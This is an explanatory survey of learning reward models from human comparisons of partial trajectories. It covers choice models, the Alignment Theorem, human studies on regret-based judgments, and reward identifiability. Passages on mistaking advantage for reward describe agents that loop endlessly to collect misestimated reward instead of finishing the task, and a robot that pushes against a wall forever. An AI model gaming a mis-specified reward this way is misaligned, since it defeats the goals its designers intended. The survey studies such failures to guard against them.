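# Learning reward models from preferences over partial trajectories

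## Partial trajectories, rewards and the choice model

Preference-based reward learning finds out what a person wants from a machine by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) makes a series of decisions and tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, such as drawing a good picture or doing a graceful backflip, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. A statistical procedure can use enough of these comparisons to estimate a reward model, a function that also scores behaviour nobody has compared.

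A partial trajectory is a finite piece of behaviour that stops before the task ends, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement or the first half of a prompt. Researchers ask people to compare these pieces instead of complete examples partly to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors video clips one to two seconds long and received an answer every three to five seconds on average. Five thousand answers took roughly five hours, which they priced at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Some tasks also have no end. In the same experiments, the agents that played Atari games received no signal when a game ended, because it would have leaked information about the goal. Their experience therefore formed one continuous episode, and people could compare only pieces of it.

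Generative models provide another reason to compare partial trajectories. A language model writes one token at a time and a diffusion model removes noise from an image in stages, so a person can judge the output before it is finished and give several judgments per run instead of one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues) uses multi-turn interactions with such models as a motivating case for learning from trajectory comparisons.

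### A prompt built in six steps

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) studies a system that writes prompts for a text-to-image model. The system starts from a base such as "a photo of a gate", then adds phrases from separate lists for ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. After each of the six steps, the user sees four images, made from four unfinished prompts, and picks a favourite. Most users in the experiments were simulated, either by a formula that encoded known preferences or by the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which was given a description of a style to look for. The evidence from human users comes from a small preliminary study.

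A *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, and an *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state, here a phrase. Schacht and colleagues let the state be the step number and attach the interesting properties to the phrases. They also note that a reward for state-action pairs becomes a reward for states if the action is counted as part of the state. Under that convention, s₅ is "step five, with this lighting phrase just added". A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from the start to the end of the task produces a *trajectory*, here the sequence s₁, s₂, …, s₆, and the number of steps, six, is the horizon H.

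A partial trajectory that starts at the first step and ends at step h is a *prefix*. For example, the base, ambience and style phrases form a prefix of length three. A *segment* may start at any step, so the composition and lighting phrases alone also form a segment. The vocabulary held about 5,000 phrases. If the six lists were equally long, they would allow about 3 × 10¹⁷ complete prompts, and no user could compare more than a tiny fraction of them. The reward model therefore has to generalize from a few phrases to the rest.

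### Reward and return

The *reward* r(s) is a number for how much the person values state s. The usual starting point is a linear form,

r(s) = θ·φ(s),

where φ(s) is a list of known numbers describing the state (its features) and θ is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature. The features of a phrase in the prompt system are 768 numbers from CLIP, a neural network that places texts and images in a common space. Two features are enough for an illustration. Let the first measure warmth of colour and the second measure clutter, and let a certain user have θ = (2, −1), a strong liking for warmth and a milder dislike of clutter. A phrase with features (0.9, 0.1) then has reward 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7.

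The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the *partial return* is the same sum over a piece of it. With a linear reward, the return equals θ times the summed features of the steps. Treating that sum as the feature vector of the whole piece is convenient, but it assumes additivity. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, approximate the reward of a trajectory additively. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, defines trajectory rewards without requiring them to add up over time. The CLIP features of half a prompt also need not equal the sum of the features of its phrases.

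### The softmax choice model

A person who compares the same two images on different days may not give the same answer. The softmax choice model, also called the multinomial logit, allows for this by making better options more likely choices without making them certain. If a person must pick the best of K options, the probability of choosing option xᵢ is

P(xᵢ) = exp(θ·φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(θ·φ(xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all K options. The quantity θ·φ(xᵢ) is the score of the option. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

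P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

Suppose four prompts have scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5 after the second step. Their exponentials are 8.17, 3.32, 2.46 and 1.65, which add up to 15.60, so the user picks the best prompt with probability 8.17/15.60, or 52%, and the worst with probability 11%. If the system shows only those two, their scores differ by 1.6, so the user picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.6)), or 83%. The odds between the two are about 5 to 1 in both cases, because in this model other options never change the odds between a given pair. This property is doubtful when two of the four images are near copies of each other. The scores here are partial returns, which is only one interpretation of what people base their choices on.

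Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities, but rescaling the scores does. Bıyık multiplies the reward by a rationality coefficient β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches certainty. For the gap of 1.6, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option is 69% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 2. Schacht and colleagues have no separate β, so their θ absorbs it, and a user with strong tastes and erratic answers looks the same as one with mild tastes and steady answers.

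The model also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues expected their contractors to make some mistakes however large the gap, so they assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. With this assumption, the 83% above becomes 80%, and the probability can't exceed 95%.

### Estimating the weights

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ under which the recorded answers were most probable. Write pₙ(θ) for the probability that the model assigned to the option the person in fact chose in question n. The regularised version, which Schacht and colleagues use, maximises

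Σₙ log pₙ(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the procedure penalises large ones. The function has no false peaks, so a standard optimiser finds the best θ. At that point a simple balance holds: summed over all questions, the features of the chosen options minus the features the model expected the person to choose equal λθ. If a user keeps picking warmer images than the current weights predict, the weight on warmth rises until the surplus is down to what the penalty allows.

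A case with one feature shows the effect of the penalty. A user makes ten comparisons between an option whose feature is 1 and an option whose feature is 0, and prefers the former in eight of them. The estimate is log(8/2) = 1.39 without a penalty and 0.90 with λ = 1. If the user prefers the former all ten times, the unpenalised likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so there is no finite estimate, whereas λ = 1 gives 1.63. This problem arises easily when there are few answers and many features, which is a good reason to regularise.

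The same principle works when the reward is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy between predicted and actual choices, which equals the negative log-likelihood when the person preferred one clip. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and discarded pairs the person could not compare.

### Comparing states, prefixes or complete trajectories

The softmax choice model can be used with different kinds of options. At step h, the system can show the user only the states that the trajectories have reached, and researchers call the user's answer *state-based feedback*. The system can also show the prefixes up to step h, as the prompt system does with its unfinished images, or wait until the end and ask about complete trajectories. The table compares all three for two prompts that differ in two phrases, using the user with weights (2, −1) and the additive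 assumption. Each pair of numbers gives prompt A first.

| Step | Phrase in A | Phrase in B | Step rewards | Prefix scores | Chance of A, states only | Chance of A, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Base | photo of a gate | photo of a gate | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 Ambience | golden haze | grey drizzle | 1.7 / 0.1 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 Style | watercolour | watercolour | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 50% | 83% |
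| 4 Composition | wide view | wide view | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 50% | 83% |
| 5 Lighting | moonlight | low sun | 0.0 / 1.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 6 Detail | carved stone | carved stone | −0.4 / −0.4 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 50% | 50% |

The last prefix comparison is between the complete prompts. A user who saw only the finished images would choose each prompt half the time, as they would if the prompts were equally good at every step. The prefix comparisons together show that A gains an advantage at the second step and loses it at the fifth.

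This is because the score of a prefix of length h is the score of the prefix of length h − 1 plus the reward of step h, so subtracting neighbouring scores leaves the reward of one step. Choices reveal only the gap between two prompts' scores, but the same subtraction works on gaps. The logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), recovers the gap from the choice probability. The gap is 1.6 after the fourth step and 0 after the fifth, so the fifth step contributed −1.6, which is the reward of moonlight minus the reward of low sun. The calculation needs many answers. With a hundred at each of the two steps, the standard error of that −1.6 would be about 0.33, larger than the error of either gap because the two errors combine.

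Final answers don't show which steps earned a trajectory its score, a problem known in reinforcement learning as temporal credit assignment. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned from comparisons of whole episodes and faced this problem, so they spread the score evenly over time. For the two prompts above, this would assign 0.37 to every step, giving the haze and the drizzle the same value. Averaging over many episodes corrects some of this, since the effect of a phrase gradually becomes clear as it appears in many different prompts. Prefix answers reveal the effect of a phrase from a single pair of prompts.

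State-based answers isolate a step without any subtraction. In practice they can be awkward to ask for, since a user would have to judge "moonlight" apart from the rest of the picture. Schacht and colleagues use them mainly for their theoretical analysis and run their experiments on prefixes.

### Early work

The sum of features came into reward learning before the short comparisons did. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with demonstrations. They observed that a competent driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes without being able to put weights on them, and they assumed that an expert's reward has the form w·φ(s) with w unknown. The value of a policy is then

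E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

where E denotes an average over the trajectories the policy produces and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected feature sums on the right settle the value of the policy for any weights. An agent that reproduces the expert's feature sums closely enough will perform nearly as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it may do so without ever recovering the true w.

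In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an agent show an expert two runs from the same starting state and ask which the expert preferred. The runs were much shorter than the task, ten steps in three of the four test problems, because short runs are easier for an expert to assess. Earlier work had required runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each state. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert prefers the run closer to what a hidden target policy would have done, and they inferred that policy rather than a reward. Their expert was a program that followed the same model, so the results show that the inference works when the model is right, but not how people answer.

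Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips they preferred and fitted a neural network as the reward, summing its outputs over each clip and feeding the sums into the two-option softmax. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in most of eight simulated robotics tasks. They also trained a simulated robot to do backflips using another 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies of whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time. Unlike the 2012 design, theirs did not assume that the environment could be reset to a chosen state, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different situations. A person's preference may therefore have reflected where a clip started as well as what the agent did.

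## What a person judges when comparing unfinished trajectories

A clip's starting point can affect how people judge it. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), one clip begins with a fast car on an open road and stops just before the car would hit a brick wall. The other begins with the car already heading for the wall and shows it swerving away with a scrape. If the reward function penalizes touching the wall but not ordinary driving, the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second.

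The softmax choice model turns scores into probabilities but doesn't specify what the scores measure, so anyone who fits a reward to people's answers has to decide that. Most researchers use partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed a score that measures the quality of the decisions in a clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed one that adds to partial return the reward the person expects after the clip ends.

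### Three scores

Take a partial trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T through the actions a₀, …, a_{T−1}, and let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. The scores are

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

cumulative advantage = Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

where each sum runs over the T steps. V\*(s) is the return that an optimal policy would collect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Their difference, the advantage, is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The cumulative advantage of a flawless segment is therefore zero, and every mistake lowers it. Its negative is the segment regret. The V in the bootstrapped return has no star because it stands for whatever future reward the person expects, and the person may be wrong.

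When every action has one certain result, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) equals r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁). The values of the intermediate states then cancel, which leaves

cumulative advantage = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀).

If a person's expectations are accurate and they imagine optimal play, a clip's cumulative advantage is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. Subtracting the starting value can change which clip a person prefers. Suppose one chess clip starts from a position worth 9 and ends, after a blunder, in a position worth 6, while another starts from a position worth 2 and holds it there by perfect defence. With no reward along the way, the bootstrapped returns are 6 and 2, and the cumulative advantages are −3 and 0. A person who judges prospects therefore prefers the first clip, despite the blunder, while a person who judges the quality of play prefers the second.

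The advantage also differs from the partial return and the bootstrapped return when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is normally a poor decision, so it has a negative advantage even in a clip where the ticket wins, but both returns include the prize.

### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy compare the scores on a grid where a robot has to reach a treasure quickly and each step gives a reward of −1. Trajectory A is a single step to the left edge, and trajectory B is two steps towards the treasure. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, so a person who judged by partial return would tend to choose A because it is shorter. A person who regards the left edge as a dead end has good reason to choose B. But if the person believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right, A is the quicker way to the treasure.

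To calculate the other two scores, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The robot starts in cell 1, and the treasure, worth 10 on arrival, is in cell 6. A cell d steps from the treasure has value 10 − d. Cells 0, 1 and 3 are therefore worth 4, 5 and 7 to a person who thinks the left edge is a dead end, and 9, 8 and 7 to one who thinks the row wraps around.

| Score | A / B, person sees a dead end | Likely choice | A / B, person believes in wrapping | Likely choice |
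|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 / −2 | A, 73% | −1 / −2 | A, 73% |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 / 0 | B, 88% | 0 / −3 | A, 95% |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 / 5 | B, 88% | 8 / 5 | A, 95% |

The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return give the same choice probabilities here because both trajectories start in cell 1, whose value cancels. They lead to different conclusions when somebody infers the reward from the answers.

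Suppose the row does not wrap and the robot's map is correct, but the person believes the row wraps. Under the cumulative advantage model, the person's answers imply that moving left out of cell 0 is optimal, with an advantage of zero. On the robot's map, that move only bumps into the wall. If the robot assumes that the person shares its map, it has to conclude that bumping into the wall is itself rewarding. With the numbers above, it would stay in cell 0 and push against the wall forever for a reward of 0, because its first step to the right would give a reward of −2.

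Under the bootstrapped return model, V absorbs the mistaken belief as a high value for cell 0, while r contains the step cost and the treasure. The robot can then discard V and plan with r and its own map, so it goes right. Marklund and Van Roy describe this as disentangling the person's goals from their beliefs.

### The premises of the Alignment Theorem

A robot needs information about which long-run behaviour a person prefers, but nobody can show a person an endless trajectory, let alone a probability distribution over endless trajectories, which economists call a lottery. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which preferences between short pieces of trajectories determine preferences between these lotteries.

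The first axiom is that a reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery's expected discounted return is v(γ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's v(γ) minus the second's has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. So the person prefers the lottery with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one with the better temporary gains.

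The axiom excludes some ordinary preferences. A person who would accept a permanently lower average reward in exchange for a treat today violates it, because in the limit a lasting difference outweighs any temporary one. A person who cares about the order of events also violates it, unless the state keeps a record of them. So does a person who dislikes risk in the total reward, since the formula uses only its expectation. Marklund and Van Roy assume the axiom instead of deriving it from simpler principles of rational choice. They also call it a strong assumption that the reward depends on a state the agent can observe.

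Under the second axiom, the person imagines every clip continuing according to the same policy π and transition probabilities P. They prefer one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with the first and continues according to π and P to the corresponding lottery for the second. P can be inaccurate and π can be a poor policy, so the axiom allows for someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps.

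The axiom requires the same π and P after every clip. A person who saw the robot bump into the left wall would presumably stop believing in wrapping, and the axiom does not cover such a change of mind. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such changes as an extension. The axiom also requires that the long-run share of time the imagined future spends in each state does not depend on where that future begins. This excludes a person who thinks that one clip leaves the robot broken for good and the other leaves it working. The axiom therefore allows clips to have only passing effects, which is a serious restriction when people are comparing behaviour that could do permanent damage.

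Read literally, the second axiom excludes even people who judge by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states and one action, where the reward is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and the person puts no value on the future. Moving from state 1 to state 2 scores 1, and a trajectory that has just arrived in state 1 scores 0, so the person prefers the move. But moving to state 2 is the worst way the trajectory in state 1 can continue, so no imagined future justifies that preference.

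They repair this by adding a fictitious third state and a fictitious second action, both with zero reward. The person imagines that the robot takes the second action after every clip and stays in the third state forever. Nothing after a clip has any value, so judging the clip by its partial return gives the same result as judging it by the imagined future. By a corollary of the theorem, the conclusion still holds for the original states and actions when the fictitious ones are removed.

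### What the theorem establishes

If both axioms hold, there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped return ranks all partial trajectories in the same order as the person does. For every such pair, r also represents the person's preferences between endless lotteries.

The existence proof starts from a reward function that satisfies the first axiom. Under the imagined future, this reward has the same long-run average from every starting point. Subtracting that average from each reward gives a relative reward, whose expected sum from any state is finite and serves as V. The total relative reward for a clip and its imagined continuation is then a bootstrapped return: the sum of the relative rewards within the clip and the V of its last state. The average depends on the person's beliefs, but it is a single constant, so subtracting it cannot change which endless lottery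 has the higher return.

The person's preferences determine r up to a positive scale and an added constant, so no pair with a different kind of reward would fit equally well. Trajectories that end in the same state have the same V, so their order depends only on r. Suppose two candidate reward functions, each rescaled to give the worst step 0 and the best step 1, disagree about some other step, with one giving it 0.6 and the other 0.4. They would then rank a long trajectory that repeats this step and one of the same length with half best and half worst steps in opposite orders, so they cannot both match the person's preferences.

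The clips that the proof compares may be impossible to film, because a real robot may be unable to repeat one step indefinitely or jump between two distant ones. Noise in the person's answers is less of a problem. If every question is repeated enough times, the person only needs to choose the preferred option more than half the time.

### Choosing by one score and learning with another

Researchers do not know which score people use, so it matters how much goes wrong when the learning model assumes the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy work out the effect of this error for unlimited data, and they also assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities in the case where people choose by cumulative advantage.

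| People choose by | Learn with partial return | Learn with cumulative advantage | Learn with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | aligned | can fail | aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| Cumulative advantage, incorrect beliefs | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| Bootstrapped return | can fail | can fail | aligned |

The bootstrapped return model can represent choices based on partial return by setting V = 0. The cumulative advantage model cannot, because it requires the best action in every state to have an advantage of zero. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad state. Every action in the bad state has a reward of −1. In the good state, staying has a reward slightly below zero and moving to the bad state has a reward of zero. A person who judges by partial return prefers a clip of moving to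 a clip of staying. The cumulative advantage model therefore learns a higher advantage for moving, and the agent trained on it goes to the bad state.

For the opposite error, suppose action a has reward 0 and action a′ has reward 0.5. The person compares a clip in which a leads to a state they value at 1 with a clip in which a′ leads to a state they value at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person chooses the first clip 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough, a learner that assumes partial return infers that a has the higher reward. This can happen even when the person's values are correct, because the error comes from which actions appear with which end states.

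The third row of the table shows a limit of the bootstrapped return. If people judge decisions by false beliefs about their consequences, those beliefs are already part of the score for each step, and none of the three models separates them from the goal. A separate V helps when people look at where a clip ended and misjudge what will come next.

### Two simulated people with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy also tested whether the reward can be recovered from a finite number of answers. In their simulation, a robot moves on a 5 by 5 grid, and two people want it to reach the top right corner and stay there. The reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both people expect the robot to make progress with 90% probability at each step and otherwise to stay put. One person knows that the robot can't pass through walls. The other believes that it can pass through a wall and come out on the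 opposite side, and therefore puts a high value on all the corners.

The people were simulated by a program that computed the bootstrapped return of each of two random trajectories of length 3, then drew a choice from the softmax model. A learner fitted a table of rewards and a table of values to these choices. In the main test, the two trajectories always ended in different states. For both people, the learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest learned reward is 0 and the highest is 1. It recovered the same reward from both, despite their different beliefs.

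That is a lot of answers for 25 states. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 15,000 choices would take 12 to 21 hours. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's value function by 2, 4 and 8, the error fell more slowly each time, because the choices depended more and more on where the trajectories ended. Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because the values then cancel, and this helped most when the values were large. The simulated people followed exactly the model that the learner fitted, so the results show how many answers are needed if the model is right, but not whether people choose this way.

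### How people choose between segments

For that evidence, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, with rewards shown as money. A player gained 50 dollars for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move lost 1 dollar on an ordinary road or 2 on brick, and the player also gained a dollar at a coin or lost one at a roadblock. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They removed 58 workers who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 workers and 1,812 preferences.

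The researchers had set the reward themselves, so they could compute the partial return and regret of every segment and check which better predicted people's answers. On answers held back from the fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to typical probabilities of 54%, 56% and 50% for the recorded answer. Regret did better, but both left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to either. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree, so regret's advantage may be smaller for pairs drawn at random.

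A separate test supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people's choices still correlated with how much each segment improved or worsened the vehicle's situation (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Knox and colleagues then fitted the weight of each part of the score to the data. In the table, the weight on partial return is set to 1.

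| Score | Value of the start | Partial return | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with V = V\* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative advantage | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of a segment's final state almost as much weight as the rewards within the segment, which is hard to reconcile with the partial return model. They gave the value of the starting state about half the weight that the regret model predicts, so their answers lie midway between the bootstrapped return and the cumulative advantage. The fitted weights lowered the loss to 0.55.

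The regret model also produced better rewards. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into smaller sets, learned a reward from each, and measured how well the best policy for that reward did in the real game. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often with about 18 to 90 preferences, and both models always did with about 180 or more. The regret model also did at least as well as a model that scored segments by partial return plus V\* of the last state. That comparison does not test Marklund and Van Roy's proposal, because the second model computed V\* from the learned reward instead of leaving the person's V free.

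The partial return model did well only because of extra data. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it, including pairs in which a segment ended early. With only the first batch of 1,437 preferences, the policy from the partial return model scored −12.7 and the policy from the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

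All these workers had just learned the rules and rewards of the game, so their beliefs about it were probably close to correct. The study therefore can't show how people choose when they misunderstand the environment, which is the situation Marklund and Van Roy's argument is about.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

If people's answers don't fit a preference model, researchers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They wanted people to express the same goals in answers that suited the learning algorithm.

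Their targets were partial return, regret and the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V\*(s_T) minus V\*(s₀). The change in expected return equals the cumulative advantage when transitions are deterministic. The two can differ when transitions are random, for example when a vehicle enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, one of which has a sheep on it. If the vehicle avoids the sheep, the change in expected return gives the segment a higher score for the lucky exit, whereas regret judges only the decision to enter. The two segments in each comparison began in the same state, so the change in expected return would lead to the same choices as a bootstrapped return with V = V\*.

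In one experiment, the interface displayed each segment's partial return or regret, and people's answers closely followed the displayed score. This is only a proof of concept, because an interface can display those scores only if somebody already knows the reward. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to apply one of the two scores, and people's answers again closely followed whichever score they had learned. When people had to apply the training to a new game, the effect disappeared for one of the two scores, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

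The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers towards the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. Training and rewording don't require knowing the reward, so they are the methods that could be used in practice. The researchers had to supply the goals to be able to check that people were expressing the right ones. If people had used their own goals, it would have been harder to tell whether an instruction had changed how they answered or what they wanted.

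### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most systems assume that people judge by partial return, but the human data fit regret better. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return. Both models sum a function of each step and put the sums into the softmax, so the fitting procedure is the same. When people choose by regret, the function it finds is an estimate of the advantage, which the system then uses as a reward.

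Using the estimated advantage as a reward would do no harm if the estimate were exact. The best actions in each state have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage, so a policy gets the highest possible total, zero, by always taking a best action. The best policies for the advantage are therefore also the best for the true reward, whatever discount factor the agent applies to the advantage. Learning can also become easier, because the immediate reward shows whether an action was a mistake. In simulations, an agent learned faster from the advantage, and from a good estimate of it, than from the true reward.

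The trouble comes from errors in the estimate, especially in its overall level. Adding the same number to every step doesn't change the choice between two segments of equal length, so the answers don't determine that number. Take the row of seven cells again, without wrapping. A step to the right has an advantage of 0 and a step to the left has an advantage of −2. If the learner's estimate is too high by 1.5 throughout, a step to the right gives a reward of 1.5 and a step to the left gives −0.5. Each round trip then adds 1 to the total, so the robot can do better by never reaching the treasure. If the estimate is too low, every round trip reduces the total and the agent tries to finish, which is harmful when it would be better to carry on.

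Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 learning runs on 90 small grids, using simulated preferences that followed regret. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage, a choice that an added constant cannot change. The two did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the agent that did better was the one predicted from whether an agent could gain by looping.

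A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, with the reward fixed at zero for every later step. In the experiments, this moved the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. The early-ending segments did the same for the partial return model in the delivery game. The remedy assumes that people consider the time after the end worthless, but someone who wants the robot to start its next job may disagree.

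Knox and colleagues apply the same account to how companies have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters compare single replies, and training then treats each reply as if nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, since a reply affects the rest of the conversation. If raters' choices reflect advantage, the function already takes the consequences into account, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The code is the same under either interpretation, but the difference would matter if developers added up scores over conversations of different lengths, because an arbitrary constant in each score could then favor long conversations or short ones.

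### The case for keeping partial return

Partial return remains popular largely because fitting it only requires adding up rewards. The regret model needs V\* and Q\* for every candidate reward the learner tries, which in principle means solving the whole task again each time. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues approximated V\* and Q\* from 70 stored policies. Fitting was slower, and the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best result from the whole run instead of the last one. The bootstrapped return avoids this planning but adds an unknown value for every state, which doubled the unknowns from 25 to 50 in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation. A free value function also makes each answer less informative about the reward.

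Wrongly assuming that people judge by partial return also does fairly little harm. On 100 simulated variants of the delivery game, learning worked better when it assumed partial return but the choices were based on regret than when it assumed regret but the choices were based on partial return. This agrees with Marklund and Van Roy's table, at least for people with correct beliefs.

The choice of clips can also remove much of the disagreement. If both trajectories end in the same state, bootstrapped return ranks them the same way as partial return. If they also start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, so does cumulative advantage, provided the person understands how the environment works. The prompt-writing system of Schacht and colleagues comes close to this case, because both prefixes start from the same base and have the same number of steps left. If later phrases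 add the same amount whatever came before them, the expected future is equal for both prefixes and cancels. It doesn't cancel if the user thinks a later phrase would suit one prefix better, for example that moonlight would suit the golden haze better than the grey drizzle.

There are two objections to partial return. The end of a segment mattered almost as much as its rewards in the human data, and unequal endings can easily reverse the learned order of two actions. These objections are strongest for short clips from long tasks such as chess, where nearly all the reward comes after the clip. The bootstrapped return is a safer choice there if enough answers are available, especially when the people answering may misjudge what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy mention a more general score that also includes a free term for the starting state. It would accommodate the half-allowance that the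 delivery workers made for where a segment began, but it would add one more unknown function to estimate.

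## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot reveal about the reward

If researchers know which score a person uses and can ask that person unlimited questions, they can measure every choice probability exactly. But two different reward functions may produce the same probabilities, and then no further answers would show which is correct. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if no other reward function would produce the same data.

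Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, call two models of a person observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of comparisons. When the person has a single objective, they write, the only ambiguity is a constant added to the reward. That is true of the scores of whole options, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But many different step rewards can give a trajectory the same score, and most of the remaining ambiguity is about how much each step contributes.

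### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. The *invariance partition* of f puts two reward functions in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

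The partitions also give an order on data sources. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. This holds whenever somebody could compute g's data from f's. For example, exact softmax probabilities show which of two options is better, so they are no more ambiguous than a list of which option wins each comparison. Some sources have no order between them because each separates rewards that the other confuses. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity.

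The same test works for applications. If g(R) is the set of optimal policies for the reward R, then a source f provides enough information to find them if and only if f is no more ambiguous than g. The learner may then pick any reward in the group.

### Potential shaping

One way to change a reward without changing the best policies is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

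R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. States where the task ends must have a potential of zero.

Suppose a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Shaping then adds 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step spent staying there, −10 for leaving and nothing for staying in the hall. If the robot enters the kitchen and stays forever, it gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it enters and leaves immediately, it gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. Every endless trajectory from the hall therefore keeps its original return.

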